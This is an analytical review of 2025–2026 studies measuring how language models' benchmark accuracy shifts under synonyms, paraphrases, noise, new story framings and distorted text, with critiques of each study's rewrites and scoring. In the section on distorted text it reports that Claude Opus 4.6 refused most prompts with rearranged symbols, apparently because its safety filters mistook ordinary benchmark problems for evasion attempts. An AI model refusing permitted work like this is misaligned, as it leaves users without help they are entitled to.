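If the failures come from a data gap, each generation of models should lose less accuracy when someone rewords a question, because its training data covers more kinds of English. If they come from a weakness in how models learn, the drop in accuracy should persist until developers change the design or the training method. Faulty tests would make the drop level off above zero, because some reworded questions no longer fit the answer marked correct.

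Studies from late 2025 and 2026 report average losses between zero and almost ten percentage points. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers changed and how they calculated the loss.

### Synonyms in exam questions

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, make the broadest case that sensitivity persists. They tested 23 models of roughly 0.3 to 235 billion parameters on reworded versions of three benchmarks. One set of rewrites replaced words with synonyms, and another changed the grammar, for example from active to passive. On the 15,858 questions of MMLU, the broad set of exam questions, synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 points and grammatical changes by 1.64. The loss from synonyms was statistically significant for 22 of the 23 models. Larger models lost more points, with a correlation of 0.84 between size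 and loss.

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend on surface vocabulary and that size doesn't make them robust. But they report no human check of the rewrites, which Llama-3.3-70B produced, and their own example is doubtful. The original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The answer is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory. In the rewrite, the options are "Equilibrium regulation", "Objective-establishing", "Anticipation-benefit" and "Ladder of necessities", although the researchers had told Llama to leave technical terms alone. A student could probably still work out the answer, but someone who knew expectancy-value theory might not recognise it as "Anticipation-benefit".

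Spoiled questions would also explain why larger models lost more points. Suppose that synonyms make a share s of the four-option questions unanswerable, so that every model guesses on them and gets 25% right. A model with an original accuracy of a then loses

s × (a − 0.25).

If s is 0.15, a model that scored 85% loses 9 points and one that scored 45% loses 3, although the rewording affected both in the same way. Two of the smallest models in the study scored only 13.3% and 25.7% on the original questions, so they had almost nothing to lose. Dividing each model's loss by a − 0.25 allows for this:

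| Model | Original accuracy | Points lost to synonyms | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 58.0% | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 62.8% | 8.1 | 21% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 80.4% | 9.3 | 17% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 77.2% | 8.4 | 16% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 57.2% | 5.7 | 18% |
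| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 71.2% | 8.7 | 19% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% |

By this measure, the largest Llama and Qwen models were somewhat less sensitive than the smallest, and size made no real difference for Gemma. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 15% of its above-chance accuracy, so in this simple model at most about 15% of the questions can have become unanswerable. Such spoiled questions could explain all of Gemini's loss but not all of the smallest Qwen model's.

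On SQuAD, where the model picks its answer out of a passage, the researchers required Llama to leave the answer unchanged. Synonyms lowered scores by an average of 3.38 F1 points, not much more than the 2.72 lost to grammatical changes. Larger models tended to lose less. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, but these results suggest that much of the loss on MMLU came from rewriting the answer options.

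### Paraphrases and noisy text

Results in the October 2026 version of *Brittlebench* suggest the same thing. *Brittlebench* edited the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, and sorted the edits into four groups. For each group, it recorded the loss in score under the most damaging edit, then averaged over the benchmarks. The table shows six of the eight models tested, with losses in percentage points.

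| Model | Typos, spacing, missing or split words | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

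Llama-3.3-70B lost 9.3 points on MMLU when Kostić and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, but only 0.9 points here, even though one of the three kinds of paraphrase also changed the vocabulary. GPT-4o paraphrased the questions but apparently left the answer options unchanged. As the researchers note, it may also have made some questions easier by putting them into more standard language.

Sensitivity to extra characters does seem to fade as models improve. Adding five quotation marks, spaces or new lines to each end of a prompt could badly disrupt the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but lowered the two commercial models' scores by less than 2 points. Typos and similar noise lowered every model's score by about the same amount. Few people write with this much noise, since by default each word had a 50% chance of being misspelled. GPT-5, used as a judge, flagged only 5 of 2,400 noisy questions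 as having lost something needed for the answer, and human annotators agreed with it on 94% of the cases both judged. Nearly all the questions were therefore still answerable, but nobody measured how often people answer them correctly.

GPT-5 lost 5.7 points on paraphrases, the main exception to the low figures in the last column. It ran with minimal reasoning, and more might have helped. But when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning, its loss under three kinds of noise fell only from 2.79 points to 2.38.

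The researchers also estimated how much of the variance in each model's correctness came from the edits. The share was about half for most open-weight models and just over a quarter for the commercial ones. This is some evidence that sensitivity to wording fades as models improve, although the figures cover every kind of edit and include any variation between runs.

### New stories for the same sums

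*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) changed the stories in GSM8K's school mathematics problems but kept the calculation and the answer. In one problem, a plague that infects people became a rumour that spreads. These rewrites are not paraphrases, because they describe different events.

The researchers tested 12 models, two of them at two levels of reasoning, and ran every problem at least five times. The average loss was 4.0 points, and all 14 results were statistically significant. GPT models lost an average of 3.6 points, Gemini models 4.3 and Llama models 4.8. Reasoning models did only slightly better than the others, with an average loss of 3.7 points compared with 4.3. Newer models were not clearly better either. With medium reasoning, GPT-5 lost 2.6 points and its successor, GPT-5.1, lost 4.5.

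Rewording alone did much less harm, lowering scores by an average of 1.2 points on ordinary paraphrases of the same problems. GPT-5 lost 1.2 points with minimal reasoning and 0.1 with medium reasoning, so its much larger loss in *Brittlebench* may be due more to those tests than to paraphrasing in general.

The losses on new stories are probably too high as well, because Singh and colleagues selected for difficulty. Three older models attempted each new version first. If their results agreed, the program kept the version only if its similarity to the original fell within a middle range. It did not apply this test when the models disagreed, so the final set contains a disproportionate number of problems that at least one model had already got wrong.

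Two people checked every new version and rejected fewer than 3%, but an example in the paper is still ambiguous. Fruit baskets cost 25 cents and vegetable baskets 100 cents. Priya "spent $1100", bought four fruit baskets and ended up with 1% of her money as change. She bought 1,088 vegetable baskets if she started with $1,100, but 1,099 if she spent that much, as the problem states. The researchers present this version as harder for models because it uses a percentage, but the careless wording may be part of the difficulty.

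The losses may also persist because models have memorised the original problems. When Singh and colleagues applied their method to other benchmarks, scores fell by about 5% on a set of puzzles from 2022, negligibly on a logic test from 2024, and not at all on a test released in November 2025. If older tests cause larger losses because models have memorised them, new models may keep losing points on GSM8K because they too have trained on it. However, the three tests also differ in subject and difficulty, so this evidence is only suggestive.

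### A small loss near the ceiling

*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) found a smaller effect with GSM-Symbolic, the set of GSM8K problems with new names and numbers. Reasoning step by step, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 97.9% of 1,000 original problems and 96.6% of the altered ones. It went from right to wrong on 18 problems and from wrong to right on 5. The margin of error on this 1.3-point loss would be about 0.9 points if the 1,000 pairs were independent, but many are variations on the same problem, so the real margin is larger. The losses were no smaller when the model wrote and ran code, at 1.4 and 1.7 points.

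This result can't establish that sensitivity is fading. It covers one model, the changes affect names and numbers rather than phrasing, and some older models also lost almost no accuracy on GSM-Symbolic. Kutakh adds that the test set was public before Haiku's training cutoff, so the model may have seen the altered problems.

At least one of Haiku's recorded failures looks like a mistake in the answer key. Pat has a flower bed 111 feet long, and her plants are 12 inches wide with 1.5 feet between them. She already owns 17 plants and will buy the rest at $6 each. The answer key gives $342, found by dividing 111 by 1.5, which ignores the plants' width. Haiku consistently answered about $162, which allows 2.5 feet for each plant and is far closer to the correct answer. Kutakh treats this as a misunderstanding by the model, while suggesting that researchers try such problems on people.

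A small loss of accuracy near 100% can also look large when measured by the growth in errors. Haiku's error rate rose by more than half, from 2.1% to 3.4%. In Kostić and colleagues' test, the largest Qwen model's error rate rose by 65%, from 14.5% to 23.9%, while the 3-billion-parameter Llama's rose by only 17%, from 42% to 49%. By this measure, the stronger model is much more fragile, although it lost a smaller share of its above-chance accuracy. Faulty rewrites make up a larger share of a strong model's errors, so growth in errors is a poor measure of fragility unless people have checked the rewrites carefully.

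### Distorted text and refusals

The gap between strong and weak models is widest on text that no one would naturally write. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) distorted problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, in 13 ways. The distortions include reversing the letters in each word, interleaving two problems, and writing a problem in a zigzag across a grid. For nearly all of them, the prompt explained how to decode the text.

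GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while two open-weight models, Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B, lost 47% and 53%. When the text ran up and down the columns of a grid, Gemini still solved 65% of the 2024 problems and Qwen about 1%. Part of the open-weight models' loss may come from overlong replies, because the researchers counted a reply as wrong if it reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens.

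All the models coped relatively well with the changes called "semantic substitutions", which are closer to ordinary language but still aren't paraphrases. One inserts "not not" before adjectives and numbers. Another replaces words with their opposites and redefines the new words, so that "most" means "least". The results therefore suggest that the leading models have become good at decoding strange text, but they don't show how those models respond to normal rewording.

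Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception among the leading models, with an average loss of 52%. It refused most of the prompts with rearranged symbols, and the researchers counted each refusal as a wrong answer. They suspect that its safety filters misclassified the odd-looking text as an attempt to get around them, but they didn't test this. A refusal doesn't show that Claude misread the problem or couldn't solve it.

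### A check on models' choices

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, tested newer models on natural rewordings of questions that have no single right answer. In one question from their benchmark, ProtectionBench, a healthy dog stands in five centimetres of clean water when an e-book reader falls in, and the model must say which it would deal with first. The main study measures how often models choose a person or animal in little danger over an object about to be damaged.

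Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded all 285 questions. Two other models checked the meaning, the constraints and the quality of the English, and 262 rewrites passed. The researchers read 50 of these and found no changes in meaning. Four models then answered each rewritten question four times.

| Model | Chose the person or animal, original | Reworded | Change in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
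| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

Every interval includes zero, so there is no reliable evidence that rewording changed the models' choices. But the intervals are too wide to rule out an effect, especially for Jev, whose rate might have shifted by as much as 22 points. Rewording could also have changed individual choices without changing the rates, if the changes cancelled out. Measuring that would require a comparison with how often the models' answers change when the wording stays the same. In the main study, DeepSeek gave both answers at least once on about 35% of the questions when it saw the same wording four times.

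### A medical test

Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, tested five models on reworded questions from MedMCQA, a large set of medical exam questions. In one example, a model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in a 72-year-old smoker with a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. After a change in the question's sentence structure, it answered "Pulmonary Edema" (fluid in the lungs).

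Across the five models, the rate of valid replies fell from 98–99% on the original questions to about 96% after changes of vocabulary and 93–95% after changes of structure. Alkaeed concludes that small changes in phrasing can produce harmful advice, but the evidence for this is weak. The conclusion describes the fall as a loss of accuracy, but the formula counts valid replies, and the study doesn't report how often the advice became dangerous. Each condition used only 100 questions, so a five-point fall could come from about five questions.

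Some of the rewording was also faulty. Replacing "fever" with "pyrexia" keeps the meaning, but the study also replaced "auscultation", which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope". The models included GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and two relatives of BERT, all several generations old by late 2026. The study gives a reason to test current medical systems, but can't show whether they have the same problem.

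### Average scores and individual answers

Faghih and colleagues also report figures for TruthfulQA, which show that an average loss can obscure many changes on individual questions. The last column gives the share of questions on which a model's result under paraphrasing differed from its original result.

| Model | Original accuracy | Average change under paraphrasing | Mismatched results |
|---|---|---|---|
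| GPT-3.5 | 52.3% | −1.3 points | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | −0.8 points | 16.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.6% | −2.4 points | 11.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | −2.6 points | 9.1% |

The stronger models are clearly more stable when measured by mismatches, although they look slightly more sensitive when measured by the average change. GPT-3.5 got nearly half the original questions wrong, so rewording could turn many wrong answers into right ones, and these gains offset most of its losses in the average. Studies that report only average losses may therefore miss real progress.

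Average scores can also fail to show problems that remain. GPT-4.1 lost only 2.6 points on average, but its results differed between wordings on 9.1% of the questions. Worst-case scores count every loss and ignore the gains, so the large losses in BenchDrift are compatible with the small average losses on paraphrased GSM8K problems.

A strong model that is barely affected by rewording in school arithmetic may still be sensitive to it on problems near the limit of its ability. In *Brittlebench*, edits to the prompt accounted for more than half of the variance in correctness on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The paper attributes this to saturation, meaning that current models have become too similar in ability for the questions to separate them. That is plausible for MMLU, but on GPQA weaker models may be guessing, and guesses change easily when the prompt does.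 Hua and colleagues also found that rankings on GPQA remained unstable after better scoring had stabilized them on other benchmarks.

The newest models tested for accuracy on ordinary paraphrases in these studies are Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. None of the studies tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5.5 or the GPT-6 models in this way. *AlienBench* (2026) includes some of the flagship models of autumn 2026, but it scores the novelty of their writing. It used six wordings of a request to describe a creature from another planet, swapping, for example, "creature" for "organism" or "imagine" for "picture". Claude Opus 5.5's average novelty score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 across the wordings, and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.13 to 5.07. Each average for the alternative wordings is based on only ten responses, so some of the variation is probably chance. The task also has no correct answer,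 so a different score doesn't mean the model misunderstood the request.
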